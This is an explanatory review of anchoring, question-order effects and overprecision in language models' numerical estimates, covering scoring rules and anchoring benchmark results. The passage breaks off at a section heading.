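# Anchoring, order effects and overprecision in language models' estimates and probabilities

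## How numerical judgments are elicited, scored and distorted

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use such models to estimate numbers that nobody knows for certain, such as next month's sales or the chance that a bill passes. The model replies with a single number, a range or a probability, and the reply depends partly on how the person asks. An estimate can shift toward a number that appears in the prompt (anchoring), and answers can change with the order of the questions (order effects). Ranges are often too narrow for the certainty attached to them (overprecision). Psychologists documented all three in people decades before language models existed, and researchers who study models have adopted many of their experiments and scoring rules.

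An *elicitation protocol* is the full procedure for getting an estimate. It consists of the wording, the order of the questions, the answer format, the number of calls, and the rule for combining the replies. A *call* is one request to a model, with no memory of earlier ones.

### How a model produces a number

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short number may be one token and a long number several. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a prompt asks for a percentage and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.5, "25" 0.3 and "40" 0.2. Twenty sampled calls will return a mixture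 of those figures, while twenty calls that take the top token will return 30 every time. This procedure doesn't require the model to have a settled estimate before it starts writing. If the model writes out its reasoning first, every figure in that reasoning becomes part of the text on which the final number depends.

A *point estimate* is a single number given as the best guess. A *probability estimate* is a number between 0 and 1 assigned to a statement that will turn out to be true or false. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for both in one question. They gave a model a person's sex and current age, and asked for its best guess of the age at death and the probability that this guess would be within, say, five years of the truth. A *stated range* is a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the true value with a given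 probability, called the range's *nominal level*. The person asking usually sets this level. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, for example, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked models for two bounds and specified in the prompt how sure the model should be that the answer lay between them.

In theory, ranges and probabilities are interchangeable. Giving a 90% range of 40 to 60 means the same as giving a probability of 0.9 to the statement "the value lies between 40 and 60". A respondent with coherent beliefs would give matching answers in either format, and much of the research on elicitation examines how far real respondents fall short of that.

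Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the text it writes or from the probabilities behind that text. *Verbalized confidence* is a probability that the model writes out, as in "80% sure". *Token probability* is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text as its next output. For example, a model answering a yes-or-no question might give "Yes" a token probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.08, with the rest spread over other tokens. Researchers commonly rescale the two to sum to one, which yields 0.9 for yes. Asked to write down its confidence, the same model may write "70%". The two figures can differ because "70%" is itself text that the model generates, with its own token probability of perhaps 0.95. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark for numerical forecasts, lists another common approach, which is to sample many answers and measure how much they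 vary.

Token probabilities describe what text comes next, so they reflect a model's beliefs about the world only loosely. A model about to write "The answer is yes" puts much of its first-token probability on "The". Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites earlier evidence that first-token probabilities can disagree with the answer the model goes on to write. Kang's own experiment treated the yes and no probabilities of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as the split of answers in an opinion poll. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the split was close to all or nothing, which left hardly any distribution to study, and changing which label stood for which answer altered several of the results. The experiment covered only one small model and forced yes-or-no questions, but it shows that a token probability of 0.99 need not mean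 the model is 99% sure.

Anyone can ask a model to verbalize its confidence, including users of commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden. Bahaj and colleagues argue that training does not generally teach models to inspect their own knowledge, so a written confidence may be as fabricated as a wrong fact. They therefore set the confidence level in the prompt instead of asking the model for one. The objection is reasonable, but it does not make stated confidence uninformative. Across the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested, answers with higher stated confidence were right considerably more often.

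### Anchoring, order effects and overprecision in people

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes the standard demonstration of anchoring. Subjects watched someone spin a wheel of fortune that produced a number between 0 and 100, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who got a 10 and 45 among those who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own partial calculation. One group of high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group had the same product written in ascending order. The medians were 2,250 and 512, apparently because people multiplied the first few terms and then adjusted upward by far too little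 (the product is 40,320). Later researchers measure the effect with an anchoring index, which divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors.

The textbook example of an order effect is a September 1997 Gallup poll, which Wang and Busemeyer (2013) describe in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, drawing on a 2002 review by Moore. Gallup asked 1,002 people whether Bill Clinton, then the US president, and Al Gore, his vice-president, were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first and half about Gore first. Clinton got 50% agreement and Gore 68% when each was asked about first, but 57% and 60% when each was asked about second, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3. Moore called this a consistency effect, because the two men's ratings moved closer together once respondents had one to compare with the other. The share of people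 who gave different answers for the two men was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. This near-match recurs across dozens of human surveys and is the "QQ equality" of Kang's title.

Overprecision means too much certainty that one's estimate is accurate. It differs from overrating one's ability or believing oneself better than others, though people commonly call all three overconfidence. In the founding study, a 1969 draft titled *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard students to give *fractiles* for unknown quantities. The 0.01 fractile, for instance, is a value that the truth has only a 1% chance of falling below. The 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles bound a 98% range, so 2% of true values should fall outside it. In the first group to give such ranges, 46% did, according to *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff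 and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments. Another group gave 99.8% ranges and missed 40% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa then showed further groups their results after ten questions and urged them to widen their ranges. Misses on the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23% in two of these groups combined, and from 21% to 9% in another.

The students' 50% ranges were also too narrow. Twice as many true values fell outside them as inside, according to a passage that the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in his blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain a third of the true values would need to be about one and a half times as wide to contain half.

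Researchers still disagree about why people do this. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it at least partly to anchoring: a person asked for an upper bound starts from the best guess and adjusts too little. They tested this with two groups and 24 quantities. One group named values at the 10% or 90% point of their beliefs. The other group saw the median of those values and stated the odds that the truth lay beyond them. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median answer was 3 to 1. Events that the first group had put at 10% happened 24% of the time, while events that the second group put at 34% on average happened 26% of the time. People therefore appeared too confident when the experimenters supplied the probability and too cautious when they supplied the value. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, gives a different explanation. In its experiments,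 people knew that they lacked knowledge but did not know how to spread their probabilities to allow for it.

A more sceptical possibility is that many people do not answer the question they are asked. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern points out that people give ranges of about the same width whether they are asked for a 50%, 90% or even 99% range. If they meant those ranges as asked, their beliefs would have an absurd shape.

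Having more data does not eliminate overprecision. In one experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, each question came with a long historical record, such as eight years of the consumer price index, yet 42% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges. On 11 of the 14 questions, copying the lowest and highest figures in the record would have produced no misses. Weather forecasters did far better in two studies, where 27% and 21% of temperatures fell outside ranges that should have missed 25%. But forecasters in another study did about as badly as students, so daily practice with feedback may help but does not guarantee well-calibrated ranges.

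### Scoring probabilities

A single probability can hardly be wrong. If a forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and the day stays dry, that was supposed to happen three times in ten. What one can check is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true: of all the statements that get a 0.8, about 80% should be true. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share correct and the average confidence, and averages the gaps. A bin that holds $n_m$ of the $N$ answers gets the weight $n_m/N$:

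$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 48 right, and 40 answers at 0.6 and gets 28 right. It is ten points overconfident in the first bin and ten points underconfident in the second, so the error is 0.10. Because this error uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall. To measure that, Michael and colleagues subtract overall accuracy from average confidence. In this example the difference is only 0.78 − 0.76 = 0.02, because the two faults nearly cancel. A reader therefore needs both measures. Across their question sets, models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of nine points, but the gap varied widely with difficulty. On the hardest version of the lifespan task, where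 the guess had to fall within one year, confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability of success was 9.6%, while on easy question sets most of the models were underconfident.

Good calibration is also cheap. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that training people for calibration alone would teach them exactly this trick. The *Brier score* removes the temptation. For yes-or-no events it is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not; lower is better:

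$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into parts. Group the forecasts by their stated probability, so that $n_t$ of them share the value $p_t$; let $\bar o_t$ be how often the event happened in that group and $\bar o$ how often it happened overall. Then

$$B=\bar o(1-\bar o)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(p_t-\bar o_t)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t(\bar o_t-\bar o)^2$$

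The first term depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster. The second is calibration error. The last, *resolution*, measures how well the forecaster separates days when the event is likely from days when it is not. Higher resolution lowers the score.

If it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who always gives a 0.3 chance of rain has no resolution and a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A second forecaster gives 0.9 on 20 days, 18 of them wet, and 0.15 on the other 80, 12 of them wet. Both have an expected calibration error of zero, but the second has a resolution of 0.09, which lowers the Brier score to 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

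The Brier score is also *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes that the probability is $q$ and reports $p$, the expected score is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero only at $p=q$. The plain distance $|p-o|$ is not a proper score. Its expected value is $q+p(1-2q)$, a straight line in $p$, so anybody who believes 60% does best by reporting 100%. An evaluator who picks the wrong formula can therefore reward overconfidence without noticing. A proper score rewards honest reporting, but it doesn't ensure that people judge their own uncertainty well. Tversky and Kahneman report that people's ranges stayed too narrow even under proper scoring.

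### Scoring ranges

For ranges the counterpart of calibration is *coverage*, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. With bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ and true values $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{\text{number of ranges with } l_i\le y_i\le u_i}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of ranges. Overprecision appears as coverage below the nominal level. One miss proves nothing, since a tenth of honest 90% ranges should miss, and small samples are noisy. With 100 independent questions, perfect 90% ranges will show a coverage that typically strays about three points from 90% by chance alone.

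Coverage is even easier to game than calibration. As Qin and Andriushchenko note, a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" has perfect coverage. A slyer forecaster could hit 90% on the nose by giving an enormous range to nine questions in ten and an absurdly narrow one to the tenth, with no knowledge of any of them. The *interval score*, which goes back to the statistician Robert Winkler in 1972, closes the loophole by charging for width. For a range with nominal level $1-\alpha$ (so $\alpha=0.1$ for a 90% range) it is

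$$S_\alpha(l,u,y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbb{1}(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbb{1}(y>u)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition after it holds and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Take a 90% range of 40 to 60 when the true value is 65. The width costs 20. The truth lies 5 above the upper bound, and each unit of miss costs 2/0.1 = 20, so the total is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. A range of 30 to 75 contains the truth and pays only for its width, 45. Had the true value been 55, the narrow range would have won by 20 to 45.

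The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the score proper. If a forecaster raises the upper bound of a 90% range by one unit, the extra width adds 1 to the penalty, but the penalty for a miss falls by 20 if the truth lies above the range. Raising the bound therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the forecaster sees more than a 1-in-20 chance that the truth lies above it. The best upper bound leaves exactly 5% of the probability above it. By the same reasoning, the best lower bound leaves 5% below it, so the range contains 90%.

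The score is in the units of the question, so in an average, one miss on a country's population would outweigh a thousand misses on percentages. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and the true value before scoring, which works for positive quantities. On that scale the narrow range above scores about 2.01 and the wide one 0.92, and both scores would stay the same if every number in the example were a million times larger. The score remains proper because the same transformation applies to the bounds and the true value.

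### When a shift is an error

Scores need a true value. Studies of anchoring and order often have none at hand, or ignore it, and look only at whether the answer moved. But movement by itself is no fault. Someone who estimates a house at $400,000 and raises the figure on learning that a similar house next door sold for $500,000 is using evidence. The test for such cases is whether the cue carried information: *a shift as such is an error only if the cue carried none*. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For an unknown quantity $\theta$ and a cue $c$,

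$$P(\theta\mid c)=P(\theta)\,\frac{P(c\mid\theta)}{P(c)}$$

If the cue is equally likely whatever the value of $\theta$, the fraction equals 1 and the estimate should not change. The wheel of fortune meets that condition because its chance of stopping at 65 did not depend on how many seats Africa had in the United Nations. Such a number is an *irrelevant anchor*. The neighbour's sale price is an *informative anchor*, which should change the estimate, so the errors to look for are changing it by the wrong amount and not changing it at all.

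Irrelevant information can distort people's estimates even when it contains no number. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a man came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. With no further details, subjects correctly put the chance that he was an engineer at 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. After reading a description that fitted either profession equally well, both groups answered 0.5, ignoring the proportions they had been given.

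The Clinton and Gore poll fits the test less well. The order in which the interviewer read the names was not evidence about either man's honesty, so the shift in answers was not a response to information about them. But there is no true percentage of people who trusted Clinton, and the poll cannot show which order distorted the answers, or whether both did.

With language models, it is hard to determine what the cue conveyed. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects saw the wheel spin and could know that the number was random, whereas a model has only the words of the prompt. In one of their conditions, Bahaj and colleagues inserted a random range and said that the writer had read in a book that this was the right answer. The researchers knew the hint was worthless, but the prompt presented it as testimony, so a reasonable reader who trusted the writer even slightly would have moved toward it. A shift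 after such a hint may reflect gullibility or good sense, and researchers cannot distinguish the two unless the prompt also discloses where the number came from.

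## How strongly an irrelevant number moves a model's estimate

Researchers test for anchoring by putting a number into a prompt and checking whether the model's estimates shift toward it. They use two designs from psychology. In the *comparison test*, the model first judges whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor and then estimates it, much as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did with the number from the wheel. In the *unrelated-number test*, the prompt gives a number that belongs to something else, followed directly by the question. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to eleven models using SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions.

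### The comparison test

In one example, the researchers ask a model how many fjords there are in Norway, add "Is it higher or lower than 2500?", and allow only the reply "Higher" or "Lower". They then ask for the number of fjords. The first exchange stays in the conversation, so the model produces its estimate from text that includes both the anchor and its own answer about it. A standing instruction tells the model to be brief and forbids it to refuse, so it has to give a number even if it has no idea.

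Huang and colleagues repeated this 100 times per question with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, sampling the replies so that they could vary. They dropped the largest 15% and the smallest 15% of the estimates and took the median of each group. The medians go into the *anchoring index*, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced for human subjects in 1995:

$$A=\frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}}-\text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}}-\text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

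Another question is how much water the world's commercial avocado growers use in a year. The true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres, and the anchors were 3.65 and 10.85. If a model's median estimate is 5.0 after the low anchor and 8.6 after the high one, the index is 3.6/7.2 = 0.5, so the estimates are half as far apart as the anchors. The index would be 0 for a model that ignored the anchors and 1 for a model that copied them. A negative value means that the high anchor produced the lower estimate. For the wheel-of-fortune medians, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36.

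The index also depends on where the researcher puts the anchors. If the high anchor for the avocados had been 75.65 and the two median estimates had stayed the same, the index would have been 0.05. Jacowitz and Kahneman dealt with this by placing their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the estimates that people gave without any anchor, so the spacing reflected how unsure people were. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) adapts 20 of their questions for twelve older models and keeps roughly those percentiles. For the highest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, its anchors are 15°F and 85°F. Huang and colleagues instead set their anchors at between 0.5 and 2.0 times the correct value. An index of 0.5 therefore may not mean the same thing under both schemes.

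Anchors set relative to the true value are not really irrelevant, because a number that always lies between half and twice that value is evidence about it. A model with no idea how much water avocados need could copy either anchor and be off by at most a factor of two, which is very good for a guess. The model also isn't told where the number came from, so part of any index measured this way may reflect sensible inference.

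### The unrelated-number test

The unrelated-number test avoids that problem by using numbers that no sensible reader would take as evidence about the answer. One prompt includes the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" before asking for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. Two others mention the number of socks in a drawer (939) and the number of notifications on a phone (514) before asking about the Amazon's trees and the shrinking of the Eiffel Tower in winter.

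There is only one anchor per question here, so no anchoring index. Huang and colleagues asked each question 100 times with the extra sentence and 100 times without it, paired the answers, and averaged the relative change:

$$R=\text{mean}\left|\frac{v_{\text{anchor}}-v_{\text{plain}}}{v_{\text{plain}}}\right|$$

If a model puts the pelican at 6 kg without the slot machine and at 7.5 kg with it, that pair contributes 0.25.

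This measure ignores direction, so an answer that falls from 6 kg to 4.5 kg after the model reads "114" counts as much as an equal rise, although it moved away from the anchor. It also picks up random variation. If a model's answers were spread evenly over 4, 6 and 8 kg and the slot machine had no influence, $R$ would still be about 0.32, because unrelated draws often differ. Huang and colleagues guard against this by also requiring a statistically significant difference between the paired answers. But with 100 pairs and that much scatter, a consistent shift of roughly half a kilogram would be significant, and the rest of $R$ would come from the scatter. The design also lacks a control sentence without a number, and some small models may give different answers after any odd remark about slot machines.

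### Results for models of 2024 and 2025

SynAnchors has 60 questions for the comparison test and 40 for the unrelated-number test. DeepSeek-R1, a *reasoning model* (which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers), drafted the questions from human examples. Human annotators then picked questions that models were unlikely to have memorized and looked up the true values. A comparison question counts as anchored if the high and low groups differ significantly and the index exceeds 0.4. An unrelated-number question counts as anchored if the difference is significant and $R$ exceeds 0.2.

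| Model | Mean anchoring index | Anchored, comparison test | Anchored, unrelated number | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
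| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Models were anchored on 22% to 61% of questions, and the two reasoning models had the lowest rates. The share of questions on which unrelated numbers anchored the model fell with model size, from over 60% in the two smallest models to 5% in Qwen3-235B. Rates differed less between models on the comparison test, where even the best model was anchored on nearly a third of questions. The anchors in that test carry some information, so this pattern would be expected if better models ignore uninformative numbers but still use plausible ones as hints.

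The 61% at the top of the range comes from a tiny model that often failed to follow the instructions, and Huang and colleagues left out any question with fewer than 30 usable answers. The published percentages fit only one set of counts: 1 anchored question out of 2 in the comparison test and 22 out of 36 in the other. Two questions are too few to judge that model on the comparison test. At the low end, GPT-4o, which does no long reasoning before it answers, was anchored on 27 of 99 questions, compared with 25 of 100 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 22 of 100 for Qwen3-235B, another reasoning model. A gap of a few questions between models that differ in many other ways is weak evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring. DeepSeek-R1 also drafted the questions, and the comparison figures for Qwen3-235B are based on 30 samples per question instead of 100.

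A threshold of 0.4 is also high. In the avocado question, the two medians must differ by 2.9 billion cubic metres, or 42% of the true value, to reach it, and a question with an index of 0.39 counts as unaffected. If a model is counted as anchored on 25% of questions, the anchors may well have shifted its estimates on many of the others.

The mean index can overstate how much models follow anchors. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index before averaging, because some models' estimates moved away from the anchor on a few questions. A model that scores +0.5 on one question and −0.5 on another shows no overall tendency to follow anchors, but its mean absolute index is 0.5. Chance differences between the medians also raise the average, since they can no longer cancel. A question with a large reversed effect even counts as anchored. Capping each index at 1.0 can lower the average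 by limiting how much extreme cases add. The published averages do not show how much each of these choices matters, but a signed average reported beside the absolute one would have.

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how anchors change the probabilities that six open models assign to a set of candidate answers. The effects were mostly toward the anchor but varied substantially between models.

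### Fixed lists of answers

Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to candidate answers can reveal an anchor's influence even when the written answer doesn't change. Suppose a model gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and "40" a probability of 0.05, and a high anchor changes these to 0.5 and 0.2. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the model writes 30 both times, and only the probabilities reveal the anchor's effect. But the measurement covers only the candidates that the researcher listed. If the anchor pushes probability toward 47 and 47 is not on the list, the researcher will miss that shift.

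A coarse answer scale causes a similar problem. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 cognitive biases. To measure anchoring, they asked a model to estimate a quantity in a control prompt, then added an instruction in the treatment prompt to first compare the quantity with a given number. The model answered both prompts on an eleven-point percentage scale, and any difference between the answers counted as the anchoring effect.

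If the eleven points are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, a model whose estimate moves from 46% to 54% will answer 50% both times, and the eight-point shift will be lost. A model whose estimate moves from 42% to 47% will answer 40% and then 50%, which doubles the shift. These errors partly cancel over many questions, but a slightly anchored model may show no effect on most questions. With a single anchor, the cause of a change is also unclear, because the treatment prompt adds both a number and an extra task, and either could alter the answer. Comparing a high anchor with a low one solves this, because the two prompts differ only in the number.

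One advantage of the scale is that all answers are in the same units, so no single question can dominate the average. Free numerical answers about subjects as different as avocados and fjords have to be made comparable in some other way.

### Anchors that the prompt labels as random

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026), Jhang uses logarithms to put results on a common scale and also tells the model where the irrelevant number came from. The study covers much newer models than SynAnchors. It mainly examines what happens when a model gives several estimates at once, but it also includes a comparison test in which the model gives a single direct answer.

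Jhang kept 36 of the 60 comparison questions from SynAnchors. Of the 24 dropped, 19 had no factual answer, such as how much one would pay for a cinema ticket, three had ambiguous units or quantities, and two had doubtful true values. Jhang wrote 24 replacements, then used 10 of the 60 questions for trial runs and 50 in the main experiment. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. Jhang told the model that the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the quantity was higher or lower. The model answered and then gave its estimate in the same reply.

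The index has the same form as before, with logarithms in place of the raw numbers:

$$A_{\ln}=\frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}})-\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}})-\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

For a quantity whose true value is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. If the model estimates 660 after the high anchor and 540 after the low one, the index is ln(660/540)/ln(900/400) = 0.201/0.811, or about 0.25. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a 10% shift counts the same for a quantity in the dozens as for one in the billions. The denominator is practically the same for every question, since the high anchor is always about 2.25 times the low one. The index is negative when the high anchor produces the lower estimate, so reversed effects lower the average.

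The index varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jhang ran with its thinking mode off, had a mean index of 0.946. Its estimates after the high anchor were typically 2.15 times those after the low anchor, out of a possible 2.25, so it came close to repeating the anchor even though the prompt had described that number as random. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a larger open reasoning model, had an index of 0.039, which corresponds to a difference of about 3% between estimates after the high and low anchors. Two commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, also had small indices.

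The result for Qwen3-8B is about as clear an error as this kind of test can produce. A model that accepts the prompt's description of the number should treat it as worthless. That description was wrong, because the number was always within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, and a model that knew nothing would have done well to copy it. But nothing in the prompt revealed this, so Qwen3-8B had no justification for relying on the number.

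The small values are harder to interpret. Jhang fixed in advance both the statistical tests and the smallest index that would matter, 0.10. For gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Jhang found no pull reliably above zero but points out that this does not prove there was none. GPT-6.1 Sol never reached the confirmatory stage because it could already answer too many of the questions in the trial runs, as could Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at both reasoning settings tested. Qwen3-8B served only as a descriptive benchmark. The results also apply to only one way of asking, since the gap between Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b shrank when Jhang requested five weighted estimates instead of one.

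Jhang names AnchorBench (Borjigin et al., 2026) as the most closely related earlier work. The benchmark separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and tests both across several pathways in the prompt. This distinction matters because earlier studies often mixed the two. For example, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when the prompt told them to ignore the hint. This result is compatible with Jhang's finding that larger models are less susceptible, because Lou and Sun's anchors were facts and expert opinions, and a model that better understands what an expert's opinion is worth might well give it more weight.

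### Questions whose answers a model knows

An anchor has little effect when a model already knows the answer. For example, a strong model today can recall the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries, or work it out from the list of members. A test made up of such questions measures the model's knowledge, even though the results are presented as resistance to anchoring.

An average anchoring index can be badly misleading. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and has an index of $a$ on the rest, its average is $(1-k)a$. A model that knows 90% of the answers and moves nine-tenths of the way to the anchor on the others will score 0.09, as will a model that knows none of the answers and moves 9% of the way on every question. In Jhang's experiment, an index of 0.04 would result if gpt-oss-120b had copied the anchor on 2 of the 50 questions and ignored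 it on the other 48, or if every estimate had moved 4% of the way. A user who plans to ask about something obscure needs to know which of these happened, but can't tell from the average.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b separately on familiar general-knowledge questions and on questions about invented quantities. The median anchoring index was exactly zero for the familiar questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented ones, with each figure based on 150 to 160 items. The model that seemed nearly immune to anchors in Jhang's experiment thus repeated the anchor almost unchanged when it had no relevant knowledge. A median of zero means that estimates could still have moved on fewer than half of the familiar questions, but the contrast is too large for that to matter.

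It is debatable whether copying the anchor is a mistake here, because an invented quantity has no true value and the anchor is the only number in the prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes the behaviour as arguably a rational use of the sole available signal. That defence is fair if the prompt doesn't say where the number came from, but not if the number is described as random. The two experiments on gpt-oss-120b differ both in what they asked about and in how they presented the anchor, so they don't show how the model would treat a random number attached to a quantity it has never heard of. That combination would be the most useful to test next, since forecasters usually ask about things nobody knows yet.

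A model may also have memorized the experiment itself. Textbooks, articles and websites have described the wheel-of-fortune experiment for fifty years, and a model trained on them might reproduce the answer of a careful subject, or of a typical one, because it has learned how the experiment turns out. *Bias by Necessity* runs this risk because it adapts questions from 1995. *Anchors in the Machine* tries to limit the risk with alternative questions and anchor pairs, and with a control meant to reduce reliance on memorized material.

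The evidence so far suggests that whether a model recognizes the effect being tested matters less than how much it knows about the quantity. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* compared prompts that named the psychological effect under study with prompts that didn't. When the effect was named, the median anchoring index for familiar questions stayed at zero, and the index for invented quantities rose slightly, although a warning might be expected to lower it. This result comes from one model, and others may react differently to being told what is being tested.

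Researchers can also choose questions that models can't answer, but such a selection soon goes out of date. Huang and colleagues filtered SynAnchors for unfamiliar facts and tested that models could not answer the questions, yet the set includes the number of trees in the Amazon, a widely reported figure of about 390 billion. By late 2026, Jhang's trial runs on ten questions, six of them from SynAnchors, were enough to show that three of the six model settings could answer too many for a fair test. Checking each model's unanchored answer to each question is a better safeguard than relying on a list screened a year earlier. That check still misses cases where a model resists the anchor while confidently wrong, a possibility that *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) notes from earlier work.

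### How far the comparison with people holds

Human studies with the comparison test usually give an anchoring index of about 0.4 to 0.6, according to Huang and colleagues. They conclude that most of the models they tested were anchored at least as strongly as people. Their figures only narrowly support this, since six of the eleven models had a mean index of 0.4 or higher, and only Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B exceeded 0.6. The use of absolute values may also have made people look less anchored relative to the models. Small and mid-sized models of 2024 moved by amounts in the human range on the same kind of task, and GPT-4o and the reasoning models moved somewhat less.

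Models and people can have similar average indices but behave quite differently. People who know a little about a subject tend to rely on the anchor a little, but *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* finds that gpt-oss-120b either ignored the anchor or adopted it. If half the questions in a test were familiar to that model and half were about invented quantities, with typical indices of 0 on the familiar half and 0.95 on the invented half, its average would be about 0.48. That is well within the human range, though the model would not have behaved like a person on any single question. DeepSeek-R1's mean of 0.28 in the SynAnchors test could come from full copying on a quarter of the questions and almost no movement on the rest, or from moderate movement on most of them. A histogram of the index across questions would distinguish the two, and would be more informative than the average for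 anyone who wants to use a model's estimates.

A human experiment takes one estimate from each of many people, whose knowledge and habits vary, whereas a hundred replies from a language model all come from one system. If that system nearly always gives the same answer, even a trivial shift will be statistically significant, which is why Huang and colleagues needed a minimum effect size as well as a significance test. Repeating the calls makes the estimate for that model more precise but doesn't show how other models would respond.

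It is doubtful that unrelated numbers have a stable effect on people with which to compare models. Critcher and Gilovich reported in 2008 that numbers that merely happened to be in people's surroundings influenced their judgments. A contributor to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a replication of one of their studies with a much larger sample found no effect. If people mostly ignore such numbers, then a small model whose estimate of a pelican's weight changes after a remark about a slot machine is showing a sensitivity to stray text that most readers don't share, rather than reproducing a human bias. The SynAnchors results suggest that larger models are much less sensitive to such text.

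## Why models move toward an anchor and what reduces the pull

Models move least toward an anchor on questions they can answer, but accuracy and confidence can differ. A model may put nearly all its probability on a wrong number, or favour the right number only slightly. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether resistance to anchors goes with accuracy or with confidence.

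### Certainty, accuracy and the size of the shift

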